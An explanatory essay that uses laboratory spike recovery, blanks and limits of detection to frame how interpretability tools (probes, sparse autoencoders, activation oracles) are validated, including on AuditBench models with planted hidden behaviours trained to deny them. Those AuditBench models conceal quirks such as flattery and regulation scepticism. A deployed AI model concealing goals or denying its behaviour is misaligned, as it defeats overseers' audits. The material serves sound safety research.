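# Spike recovery and reference materials as models for validating AI interpretability tools

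## What laboratories and interpretability researchers each need to check

Analytical laboratories use spike recovery to check their own methods. A chemist adds a known amount of a substance to a real sample, analyses the sample in the usual way and compares the result with the amount added. A reference material, which is a sample whose contents have already been established, serves a similar purpose. Researchers in AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, similarly need to check whether their tools describe a language model's inner workings correctly. This matters because at least one company now uses such descriptions when it examines a model before release. The usual test is to train a chosen behaviour into a model and see whether the tool finds it, which looks much like spiking a sample.

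### A pesticide in spinach

Thiamethoxam is an insecticide that growers spray on spinach. Part of it soon turns into a second insecticide, clothianidin, in the plant. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Dissipation Behavior and Acute Dietary Risk Assessment of Thiamethoxam*, measured how much of each stays on the leaves in the days after spraying. They chopped the spinach, shook ten grams of it with a solvent, cleaned the extract and ran it through a liquid chromatograph, which separates the compounds, and a tandem mass spectrometer, which picks out the two insecticides by mass.

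The instrument outputs a peak on a chart. To turn the peak into a concentration, the chemist runs several solutions of known strength, draws a line through the results (the calibration curve) and reads the unknown sample off that line. Spinach extract is full of other compounds, and in this trial they cut the signal by 27% for thiamethoxam and by 52% for clothianidin. If the chemist had drawn the line from pesticide in pure solvent, spinach with 0.10 milligrams of clothianidin per kilogram would have come out at about 0.048, less than half the true amount. That figure would have looked plausible, because the peak would be in the right place and spinach might well contain that amount. Yang and colleagues avoided the error by mixing their calibration solutions with extract from unsprayed spinach.

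The substance to measure, here clothianidin, is the *analyte*, and everything else in the sample is the *matrix*. A *matrix effect* is a change in the reading caused by the matrix, such as the 52% loss. A *blank* is a sample known to contain none of the analyte. Yang and colleagues grew their blank spinach on a control plot, separated from the sprayed plot by a buffer strip. They then added both pesticides to portions of it at four levels, from 0.01 to 5 milligrams per kilogram, and analysed five portions at each level like any other sample. The added amount is called a *spike*, and the share of it that the procedure measures is the *recovery*. Average recoveries ranged from 94.5% to 105.5%. If the chemists had used the pure-solvent line, recoveries of clothianidin at the lower levels would have been about half, and they would have noticed the error.

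A recovery is only as reliable as the "known" amount used to calculate it. Yang and colleagues bought clothianidin of 99.9% purity, dissolved ten milligrams of it in ten millilitres of solvent and then diluted the solution. Their *reference value*, the figure they compared the result with, depends on the supplier's purity figure and the accuracy of the balance and glassware. NIST, the US national measurement institute, calls a result traceable when written records link it to a reference through an unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty. A *certified reference material* is a homogeneous, stable material with an assigned value, a stated uncertainty and documented traceability.

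Then there is the spinach that people eat. Chemists call a sample *natural* (or "incurred") if it acquired its analyte without the tester's doing. Clothianidin makes the point nicely, because nobody sprayed it in this trial; it formed in the plant and peaked three to five days after the thiamethoxam went on. The spikes had sat on chopped leaf for about half an hour. A residue that has spent days in living tissue may be harder to extract, so a good recovery from spikes does not quite settle how well the method works on natural samples. (Reference materials raise a similar worry, under the name *commutability*: whether different procedures relate to one another on the material as they do on real samples.)

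These checks are ordinary laboratory practice. *Collaborative validation of the QuEChERS procedure for the determination of pesticides* (Sack, Smoker and colleagues, 2011) describes how seven US Food and Drug Administration laboratories ran much the same checks on a method for 173 pesticides, using oranges, carrots and spinach. The clean controls gave no false positives, and 165 of the pesticides had recoveries between 70% and 130%. The other eight fell outside that range with the same instrument and procedure. A laboratory validates a method for a particular analyte in a particular matrix, and a good result for one compound is little evidence that the method will work for another.

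### Inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. To write a reply, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes it to the next layer. These lists are the model's *activations*, and they change with every text. The model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine how one layer's activations turn into the next layer's, and they stay the same once training ends.

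Training sets the weights, usually in two stages. In *pre-training*, developers have the model predict the next token over a very large body of text and adjust the weights slightly after each batch of errors. *Fine-tuning* continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers politely and refuses dangerous requests. Nobody writes the behaviour down as a rule at either stage, so if the finished assistant flatters its users, there is no line of code that tells it to.

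A *black-box* tool uses only the prompts sent to such a program and the replies it returns, while a *white-box* tool reads or changes the program's activations or weights.

### Six white-box tools and what people conclude from them

The simplest interpretability tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. The probe then gives each new text a score. This score supports only the conclusion that the two groups differed in some way that affected the activations. The difference could be in wording or topic, but users conclude that the model represents whether the statement is true.

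A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labeled data, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long dictionary. It outputs a list of the active features and their strengths. A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most and gives it a label such as "AI governance". Users read the label and conclude that the model is processing that concept. The method can fail if the dictionary lacks a concept or a label misdescribes its feature.

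With the logit lens, a researcher takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's activations into next-token probabilities. This produces a ranking of tokens. If "rabbit" ranks high many layers before the end, the researcher infers that the model already leans towards that word at that layer.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracts one set's average activation from the other's, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes. Researchers use the altered text to support a causal claim, such as that the direction controls honesty or refusal. That claim needs a comparison with random directions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* that pushing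 the open model Llama-3.1-8B along a "harm" direction flipped 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal. In a later control run that also tested random directions of the same length, the harm direction flipped no replies, while some of the random directions flipped more than half of the replies close to the borderline.

An activation oracle answers questions in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to accept another model's activations as part of their input. The oracle's prompt holds placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, with the oracle's own activation $h$ and the activation $v$ from the model under study, the method computes

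$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

so that $v$ enters at a standard size whatever its source. The training set had about a million examples whose answers the researchers could read off the source text: what instructions the assistant had, whether a review was positive, which words came before or after. They then turned the oracle on twenty models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another experiment the input was the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the model it came from, on the same prompt. Comparing a model's internals with its parent's in this way is *model diffing*, and it let the oracle identify, for instance, that one model's fine-tuning had been about risky financial advice, from a prompt that had nothing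 to do with money.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points to a confound in interpreting an oracle's correct answers. The oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone, without access to anything else the model computed. This confound affects questions such as whether a review was positive, but it mostly doesn't affect the secret-word test, because the secret word does not appear in the prompt.

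The newest of the six is the natural-language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs. Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

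$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average over many texts. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, 1 is perfect, and their autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. From the paragraphs, a user draws the boldest kind of claim on this list: that the model represents something it never writes, such as a suspicion that it is being tested.

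That formula doesn't require the sentences to be true, though, and a fair number are false. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat over training while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the output for its themes and trusting a specific statement more when it recurs over several tokens.

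### Why nobody can look up the answer

Somebody caught the false chronicle because they could compare it with the passage. A statement about what the model represents can't be checked this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that in general they lack ground truth for what an activation encodes, and that a model's belief that it is under test is unobservable. They instead checked how the tool's output changed with the conditions. If the tool really picks up that belief, it should do so more often on test transcripts than on ordinary use, and less often after someone rewrites the tests to look realistic. Both happened. This is decent evidence that the output tracks something relevant, but the tool could still report the belief too often or too rarely.

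Interpretability researchers can occasionally check a tool's output against a record. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or Korean. The autoencoder's text repeatedly included the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. This is about as good a confirmation as the field gets, but while the data show where the behaviour came from, they confirm only indirectly what the activations held at any one token. For most of the behaviour that worries safety researchers, such as a concealed goal, they don't know which records to check or whether any exist.

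### Models with a known behaviour

Interpretability researchers usually test their tools on models where they know the right answer in advance. For this, they use a *model organism*, a language model trained to show a chosen behaviour. This *planted behaviour* is also called a quirk.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of models with planted behaviours so far, with 56 models and 14 different behaviours. These include always flattering the user, giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and voicing doubts about AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up. All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model, and the researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 sample conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented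 documents that described it.

At that stage the models were too easy a test. Models whose hidden behaviours had been planted through documents admitted them on about 51% of the test prompts that asked. The researchers therefore trained every model further not to make such admissions, using two methods to produce two versions of each. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them, there were 56 models in total.

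They also checked that each model organism showed its planted behaviour. For each one, they generated 50 scenarios that should bring out the behaviour and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 10. The share of replies that scored 5 or more is the model's *expression rate*, the proportion of relevant prompts on which it shows its planted behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

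Such models let researchers measure a tool's value by counting how often it helps find a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues built an *investigator agent*, an AI system that examines a target model with a given set of tools and then reports ten guesses about its behaviour. On one of the models with doubts about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with a black-box tool that forces the first words of the model's replies, using prompts written by a helper model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes these auditing games as a prominent way to measure the value of interpretability tools, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the gains carry over to behaviours that were not planted.

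The term "model organism" hides some of that doubt. In biology, a model organism is a species such as the lab mouse, which biologists took from the wild and study because they expect it to resemble other wild species. The LessWrong post *on model organisms 1* argues that the AuditBench models are closer to strains of mice that reliably develop something like Alzheimer's disease. Researchers engineered the symptom in those mice, but the underlying illness may not be the one patients have. The post suggests calling the AuditBench models "pathology" or "trait" models instead. That is a better description, although "model organism" has stuck.

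### The two vocabularies side by side

| Laboratory term | In the spinach trial | Counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Analyte | Clothianidin | The behaviour or internal state to find, e.g. doubts about AI regulation |
| Matrix | The rest of the leaf | The rest of the model and its context |
| Blank | Spinach from the unsprayed plot | The same model without the planted behaviour |
| Spike | Clothianidin from a bottle | The planted behaviour |
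| Spiked sample | Blank spinach plus the spike | The model organism |
| Instrument | Chromatograph and mass spectrometer | The tool |
| Recovery | 94.5% to 105.5% (both pesticides) | The share of planted behaviours that an investigation finds |
| Reference value | A weighed amount of known purity | The trainers' record of what they planted, plus the expression rate |
| Natural sample | Spinach from a field | A model whose behaviour arose in ordinary training |

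These pairings don't come from any source, and no author seems to have explicitly compared spike recovery with interpretability. Reblitz-Richardson comes closest, treating interpretability measurements as instruments, warning that a broken instrument can return "a plausible number instead of an error", and asking researchers to calibrate against positive controls, which are cases where the instrument should detect something.

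One of its six documented failures closely resembles a recovery test. The task was to split a model's total push towards refusing a request into contributions from its separate components. The contributions should add up to the total, a ratio of 1. On the open model OLMo-3-7B, the ratio was 3.05, which a laboratory would report as a recovery of 305%. The result passed because the check had a lower limit of 0.90 but no upper limit. This model rescales each block's output before adding it to the running total, and the calculation had left this step out. Including it brought the ratio to 0.9999, and the check now has an upper limit of 1.10. All six failures come from a single research programme with four models, so how common such failures are elsewhere is unknown.

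The comparison in the table still needs testing, and some rows already look weaker than others. Clothianidin from a bottle is the same molecule as clothianidin from a plant, but nobody can say that a planted dislike of regulation is the same as one a model picked up in ordinary training. The chemist can also measure a spike in milligrams, while a model's expression rate depends on which prompts the tester chose.

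The comparison in the matrix row is also imperfect. A chemist keeps the added volume small so that the sample changes little, whereas planting a behaviour means retraining the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of the model's internals, which may make their models easier to audit than models whose behaviours were not planted. Their blank is not entirely clean either, because the original Llama has habits of its own that they did not remove. An agent that spends its ten guesses on those habits may be right about every one and still be scored as a failure.

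## Running blanks and finding the limit of detection

Laboratories have a milder form of AuditBench's problem with its blank, because an instrument usually gives some reading even for a sample that contains none of the substance being measured. Chemists therefore measure blanks many times to learn how high the readings go by chance, and they count a result as a detection only if it is above that level.

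### What different blanks rule out

Eurachem's *Blanks in Method Validation* (2025), a guide from a European network of analytical chemists, sorts blanks partly by what they contain. A *procedural blank* has no matrix. In the spinach trial, it would be a tube of water that goes through the same shaking, cleaning and injection as the leaves. A clothianidin peak from that tube must come from the solvents, the glassware or the instrument. A *sample blank*, such as spinach from the unsprayed plot, can also reveal a leaf compound whose peak falls in the same place as clothianidin's.

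Environmental laboratories often use the term *method blank*, which the Code of Maine Rules defines as a sample of similar matrix, "when available", that is free of the analytes and is processed with the batch. Some compounds are so widespread that no blank matrix exists for them.

In interpretability, a network with random weights is something like the tube of water, although no source makes this comparison. The architecture and the tool are the same, but the network has not been trained. A tool that gives no false readings on random networks may still give them on a trained model, which contains many more things that could look like the target.

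### From blank readings to a limit of detection

Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, explain the calculation that clinical laboratories use. It comes from EP17, a guideline of the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). The laboratory first measures blanks repeatedly and computes the *limit of blank*,

$$\text{LoB} = \text{mean}_{\text{blank}} + 1.645 \times \text{SD}_{\text{blank}}$$

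where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings scatter. If the readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of them fall below this value. The other 5% exceed it by design, so one blank in twenty will look as if it contained a little analyte.

The limit of blank doesn't tell the chemist how much analyte a sample needs before the method will reliably pick it up. For that, the laboratory measures samples with a small known amount and computes the *limit of detection*,

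$$\text{LoD} = \text{LoB} + 1.645 \times \text{SD}_{\text{low}}$$

A sample whose readings average exactly this value will fall below the limit of blank only 5% of the time.

Here is an invented example. A probe gives each transcript of a model's conversations a deception score. Transcripts without deception have a mean score of 0.10 and an SD of 0.04, and transcripts with faint deception have an SD of 0.05. Then

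$$\text{LoB} = 0.10 + 1.645 \times 0.04 = 0.166$$

$$\text{LoD} = 0.166 + 1.645 \times 0.05 = 0.248$$

A score of 0.20 counts as a detection because it is above 0.166. But deception faint enough to average 0.20 would score below 0.166 about one time in four, and the researcher would miss it. If a transcript scores 0.12, the researcher can say that the probe would probably have detected deception at the 0.248 level or above, but can't rule out fainter deception.

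An older shortcut skips the low-level samples and sets the limit of detection at the mean plus two SDs of about 20 blanks, which would be 0.18 here. Deception that averages 0.18 would then go unnoticed half the time. Armbruster and Pry quote an old complaint that this method "defines only the ability to measure nothing". Under EP17, the laboratory checks its calculated limit of detection by measuring samples at that level. If more than 5% of the readings fall below the limit of blank, the limit of detection is too low. The *limit of quantitation* is the lowest level at which the measured value is accurate enough to use. It can equal the limit of detection but is often higher.

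The number and variety of blanks matter too. Armbruster and Pry recommend 60 measurements on at least two instruments for a manufacturer that sets a limit, and 20 measurements for a laboratory that verifies one. CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability Implementation Guide* specifies at least two different blank samples and three different days. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Method Detection Limit*, many laboratories measured their detection limit right after servicing the instrument and so got a best-case figure. Since 2016, laboratories have had to spread the samples over the year. By the same reasoning, sixty transcripts from a single model on a single topic would be a poor set of blanks for a probe.

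The 2016 revision also changed the formula, so laboratories now compute one limit from spiked samples and another from method blanks, and use the higher one. EPA's reason is that detectors have become so sensitive that contamination in the laboratory can affect the limit more than the instrument does.

When blank readings don't follow a bell curve, a laboratory can rank them instead. *Development of an assay of plasma neurofilament light chain*, which describes a blood test for a nerve protein, uses the value at position 57.5 out of 60 ranked blanks. Armbruster and Pry prefer the raw signal because many analysers report every signal below some floor as zero, which hides how much the blanks vary.

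### Why 1% is a lot when the behaviour is rare

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains the behaviour that a developer is looking for. The tool catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million transcripts, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Behaviour absent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The share of flags that are true is

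$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0089$$

or slightly under 1%. A reviewer would read about 112 flagged transcripts for each real case. If the developer put the threshold at the limit of blank, with its 5% false positives, only about one flag in 560 would be true.

The same tool would look excellent on a benchmark where half the transcripts contain the behaviour, because about 99% of its flags would be correct. The share of correct flags means little unless we know how common the behaviour is, and nobody knows that for behaviours like concealing goals.

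Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the flags true, but the probe then misses more deception. For half the flags to be true, the false-positive rate must fall to about 9 in 100,000. In the invented example, that moves the threshold from 0.166 to about 0.25, and deception must then score about 0.33 on average for the probe to catch it 95% of the time. These scores assume that the bell curve holds far out in the tail, which sixty blanks can't establish. If *n* independent blanks give no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so checking the rate directly would take about 33,000 blanks without a false positive.

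An easier option is to run a second test on everything the first one flags. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 81 true and 100 false flags would remain, so about 45% of the remaining flags would be true. But two tools that read the same activations may well make the same errors, which would make the gain smaller.

### Networks that have learned nothing

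In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues show in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that the same can happen with language models. They took BERT, an early language model, replaced its weights with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several of the main directions in which its activations varied correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

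Chance can explain some of the correlations, but the probe also succeeds because a random network still computes its activations from the words. A sentence with "awful" produces different activations from a sentence with "wonderful", and a probe can learn to use the difference. The activations do contain this information, but it didn't come from training, so the probe's success is no evidence that the model has learned to represent sentiment.

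Other methods have the same problem. Adebayo and colleagues (2018, cited by Méloux and colleagues) found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, could still look plausible after they randomised the network's weights. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features from untrained language models. In the same year, Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods for matching a network's internals to a proposed algorithm can, in general, find a match in a random network. These results show that the methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks, but not that those explanations are as good as the ones for trained networks, which is the comparison a user needs.

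Méloux and colleagues propose a test that makes it. A researcher applies the tool to the trained network and gets a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as the probe's accuracy. The researcher then applies the same tool to $B$ randomised versions of the network and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\,\}}{B + 1}$$

where the top line counts the random networks that did at least as well. They used 20 random versions, so the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. To pass at the usual 5% level, the trained network had to beat all twenty.

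For sentiment, probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer passed this test. BERT may still encode sentiment, because the test is strict with so few random versions and the later layers did show a growing advantage over them. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

In their third experiment, Méloux and colleagues used probes on the small open model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For a more selective blank, they randomised most of the network but kept its trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, which already contained some geographic information. Probes on the final layers still predicted location clearly better in the real model than in the randomised one, so the later layers must have added to that information. A fully random network couldn't have supported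 this conclusion, because it would also have lacked the geographic information in the embeddings.

Méloux and colleagues themselves call passing such a test "a very low bar". A finding that fails the test may still be true, but the tool hasn't provided evidence for it.

### Runs in which nobody changed anything

Some researchers want to use the model itself as the instrument. They alter its activations while it processes a prompt, then ask it whether it detected any change in its own computation. The blank is a *sham* run, with the same prompt and question but no alteration.

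Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models this way. The score depends on both kinds of run. If $H$ is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change and $F$ is the share of sham runs in which it does, then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A model that always answers yes catches every alteration, but $H$ and $F$ are equal and it scores zero. One that always answers no also scores zero, even though its record on the sham runs is perfect.

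Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved almost exactly like that, answering no whether or not anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of runs from Qwen and a Mistral model, the AUROC was about 0.5007. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Ferrara also calculated that any advantage the data could have missed was below 0.15 percentage points.

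Such a result could also mean that the test was not sensitive enough. To check this, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report this type of alteration and put it through the same procedure. The copy was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, with alterations that were not used in training, so the procedure can register a strong report when there is one. Ferrara points out that 100 runs without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. The same limit applies to Lindsey's earlier experiments, which Ferrara describes as having no false positives in 100 sham trials. A false positive rate of 3% would be far too high for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts.

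A linear probe also found the alteration easily, telling altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. As a blank, Ferrara assigned the labels "altered" and "sham" at random and retrained the probe, 200 times for each model. With only 48 items in the test set, 5% of these probes reached about 62.5% accuracy or more. That figure is in effect a limit of blank, found by ranking the shuffled results, although Ferrara doesn't use the term. An accuracy of 60% would therefore not have counted as detection, even though it is above the nominal 50%.

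Ferrara's original rule for this check was wrong because it required every shuffled result to stay within ten percentage points of chance. The largest deviation grows with the number of shuffles. It was 12.5 points after five shuffles and 22.9 after 200, so more thorough testing made the check harder to pass. EPA's procedure avoids this by using a fixed percentile, so a laboratory with 100 or more method blanks leaves out the highest one.

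Qwen always answered "no", but Ferrara also asked how confident it was in that answer, and its confidence was lower after a real alteration, with an AUROC of 0.647. The constant "no" hid this difference, much as the analysers that print zero for every weak signal hide those signals. Someone who looked only at the printed answer would set the limit of blank at zero and conclude there was nothing to measure.

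### A known positive that scores below the blanks

Reblitz-Richardson tested a tool on both a blank and a positive control, and the positive control scored lower than the blank. The aim was to find out whether a model's decision to refuse a request draws on its representation of morality. The tool took a direction in activation space, such as the one that separates refusals from compliant replies, and measured how much of its length lay within a three-dimensional "moral subspace", on a scale from 0 (wholly outside) to 1 (wholly inside).

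For the blank, Reblitz-Richardson used random directions that varied in the same pattern as the model's real activations. The 95th percentile of their scores was 0.557. The positive control was a set of moral directions, each measured against a subspace built without it. At the last token before the reply in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, these directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47, so they didn't stand out from random ones even though they were moral by construction. A low score at that position therefore could not show that anything was absent. If the refusal direction had scored 0.30 there, for example, that would not have shown that refusal has little to do with morality.

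The cause was a lack of room. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use with the *participation ratio*,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of the main directions of variation. At this position it was 14.7. Three dimensions are a large part of fifteen, and a typical random direction will have about $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$ of its length inside them by chance. That is right in the middle of the positive control's range. With 40 effective dimensions, roughly what the same model had over the text of the request, the figure would be 0.27 and a real moral direction would have space to stand out.

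Reblitz-Richardson doesn't use EP17's terms, but in those terms the known positives were below the limit of blank. The limit of detection, whatever its value, was higher than anything the researcher had reason to expect from a real sample.

The blanks can also be too high. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance over the text of the request. Nearly all the random directions pointed along it, and their 95th percentile reached 0.92. As in the contaminated laboratory that worried EPA, the background sets the limit, not the detector. Reblitz-Richardson's remedy is to rescale all dimensions to the same spread before measuring, but the paper warns that this can also flatten a real signal.

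To catch such failures, Reblitz-Richardson recommends a *positive-control ladder*. Before reporting that something is absent, researchers should compare four values: the floor of the scale, the matched null, the measurement and the positive control. If the positive control does not lie above the null at the same position and in the same format, the measurement is inconclusive. The report should also state the smallest effect the test could have detected, which is the equivalent of a limit of detection.

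The advice seems logically sound, but little evidence supports it. Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated this failure in one of four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the corresponding position was also narrow, yet the positive control was above the null, at 0.53 against 0.48. A researcher relying only on the participation ratio would have rejected a usable position. The programme's record also includes only failures that somebody caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many the ladder would miss.

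### When the blanks come back clean

A tool can pass its blanks and still lead people to wrong conclusions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) separates the two problems with three rates. Call the test under study $G$ and an independent check $H$, each equal to 1 when a candidate passes. With a set $V$ of nulls, which are candidates known to be empty, and a set $P$ of genuine ones,

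$$\text{NAR} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c \in V} G(c), \qquad \text{PAR} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{c \in P} G(c)$$

$$\text{CAR} = \Pr\left(H(c) = 1 \mid G(c) = 1,\ c \notin V\right)$$

The *null acceptance rate* (NAR) is the false-positive rate on blanks, and the *positive acceptance rate* (PAR) is the share of genuine candidates that pass. The *consequence agreement rate* (CAR) is the share of passing candidates that the independent check also supports.

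One test in the study, meant to confirm a proposed map from one model's activations to another's, wrongly passed 12 of 20 blanks (null evaluations). A map passed if it predicted the second model's activations well on new text, or if the two sets of activations scored above 0.5 on linear CKA, a common measure of similarity. One kind of blank was the real map followed by a random rotation, which ruined the map's predictions but left the CKA score unchanged. CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so more data would not have fixed this.

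The researchers then changed the first model's activations at one position, used the map to transfer that change to the second model, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. All 20 nulls failed this test, and all four genuine maps passed.

The other test, for sparse autoencoder features, looked much better on its blanks. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured *enrichment*, which is how much more often a given token comes next when a feature is active than in general. A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4. The blanks were random directions, scrambled features, features buried in noise and features that were almost never active. The paper tested one of each at four places across two small Pythia models, and none of the 16 passed.

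People tend to read an enriched feature as one that the model uses to predict that token. To check this, the researchers removed each feature's contribution from the activations and measured how much worse the predictions became. For a feature $f$ and its token $C$, they computed

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{SE}}$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction error where the token comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature had support if $S_f$ was above 1.96 and removing it made predictions of its own token worse.

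They took the 150 most enriched features at each of the four places and could test 405 of these 600. Most of the rest had a token that was too rare in the test text. For 118 of them, it was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred in only one article. The ablation supported 45% of the 405 features, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls, which were features of similar activity with a different top token. Enrichment is clearly informative, but more than half of the enriched features they tested did not show the effect that their label suggests.

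The gap is large either way, but the exact figures call for some caution. The 0.5% is based on a majority of each feature's three controls. Using only the first control gives 2%, which is the fairer comparison. The researchers also revised the analysis after seeing a first run, in which the shares were 46% and 7%.

A more serious concern is that the ablation test may have missed real effects. The researchers checked it with directions that should strongly affect the intended token. This positive control failed in the larger Pythia model because, at one of the two places, removing the direction usually hurt other predictions more than the intended one. The control worked in the smaller model, where the test detected 90% of the directions. Ablation supported 40% of the enriched features in that model, so an insensitive test probably isn't the main reason the others lacked support, although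 real features may have weaker effects than the control directions. Adding a feature where it was normally inactive supported 65% of them, and 30% had support from neither intervention.

The 16 clean blanks were also rather easy to reject. None had an enrichment above 1.2, against a threshold of 4. The real features from which some of them were made scored between 137 and 187. In an earlier run that defined a feature's token differently, one of the noisy features passed with a score of 69. Even if the 16 blanks were independent, zero passes would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 17%.

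A set of blanks with no false positives therefore puts an upper bound on the false-positive rate for blanks of that kind, and the bound falls only as the number of blanks grows. The result is more informative when the blanks are harder, which is a reason to use complete, benign models with distinctive behaviors, as one audit of frontier models has done. But Qwen's constant "no" would pass any number of sham runs, so measuring how much of the analyte a tool misses requires samples that contain it.

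## Adding a known amount and measuring what comes back

To find out how much of an analyte a method misses, a chemist splits a sample into two portions and analyses the first one as it is. The chemist then adds a known amount of the analyte to the second portion, mixes it in and analyses that portion in the same way. The recovery is the rise in the reading divided by the amount added:

$$R = \frac{x_{\text{spiked}} - x_{\text{unspiked}}}{x_{\text{added}}}$$

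Suppose the first portion reads 4.0 units, the chemist adds 10.0 units to the second, and the second then reads 12.5. The recovery is

$$R = \frac{12.5 - 4.0}{10.0} = 0.85$$

or 85%. Dividing 12.5 by the expected 14.0 would give 89%, which is too high, because the 4.0 comes from the same imperfect method. If the method loses 15% of everything, the sample held about 4.7 units to begin with and 14.7 after the spike, and 12.5 is 85% of that.

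The chemists in the spinach trial had leaves from an unsprayed plot, so they had almost nothing to subtract. Without such a blank, the size of the spike matters. *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement* (Thompson, Ellison and colleagues, 1999) recommends adding at least as much analyte as the sample already contains. If each reading scatters by 0.2 units, the difference between the spiked and unspiked readings scatters by about 0.28. That is 3% of a 10-unit spike, but more than half of a 0.5-unit spike.

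### Yield and apparent recovery

Chemists have long used the word "recovery" for two different quantities. Thorburn Burns, Danzer and Townshend (2002), in *Use of the terms “recovery” and “apparent recovery” in analytical procedures*, separated them on behalf of IUPAC, the international body that standardises chemical terminology. They reserve *recovery* for the yield of a step such as an extraction, and call the final result divided by the reference value the *apparent recovery*:

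$$R = \frac{Q_{\text{yield}}}{Q_{\text{original}}}, \qquad R' = \frac{x_{\text{observed}}}{x_{\text{reference}}}$$

Apparent recovery can be 100% even when the yield is lower. If a solvent extracts only 60% of the analyte, and the calibration samples go through the same extraction, both signals shrink by the same factor and the final figure is still correct. In the spinach trial, calibrating with finished extract corrected for signal loss in the instrument, but not for any pesticide left behind in the leaf during extraction. The trial's apparent recoveries of 94.5% to 105.5% therefore suggest that the extraction lost little of the spike.

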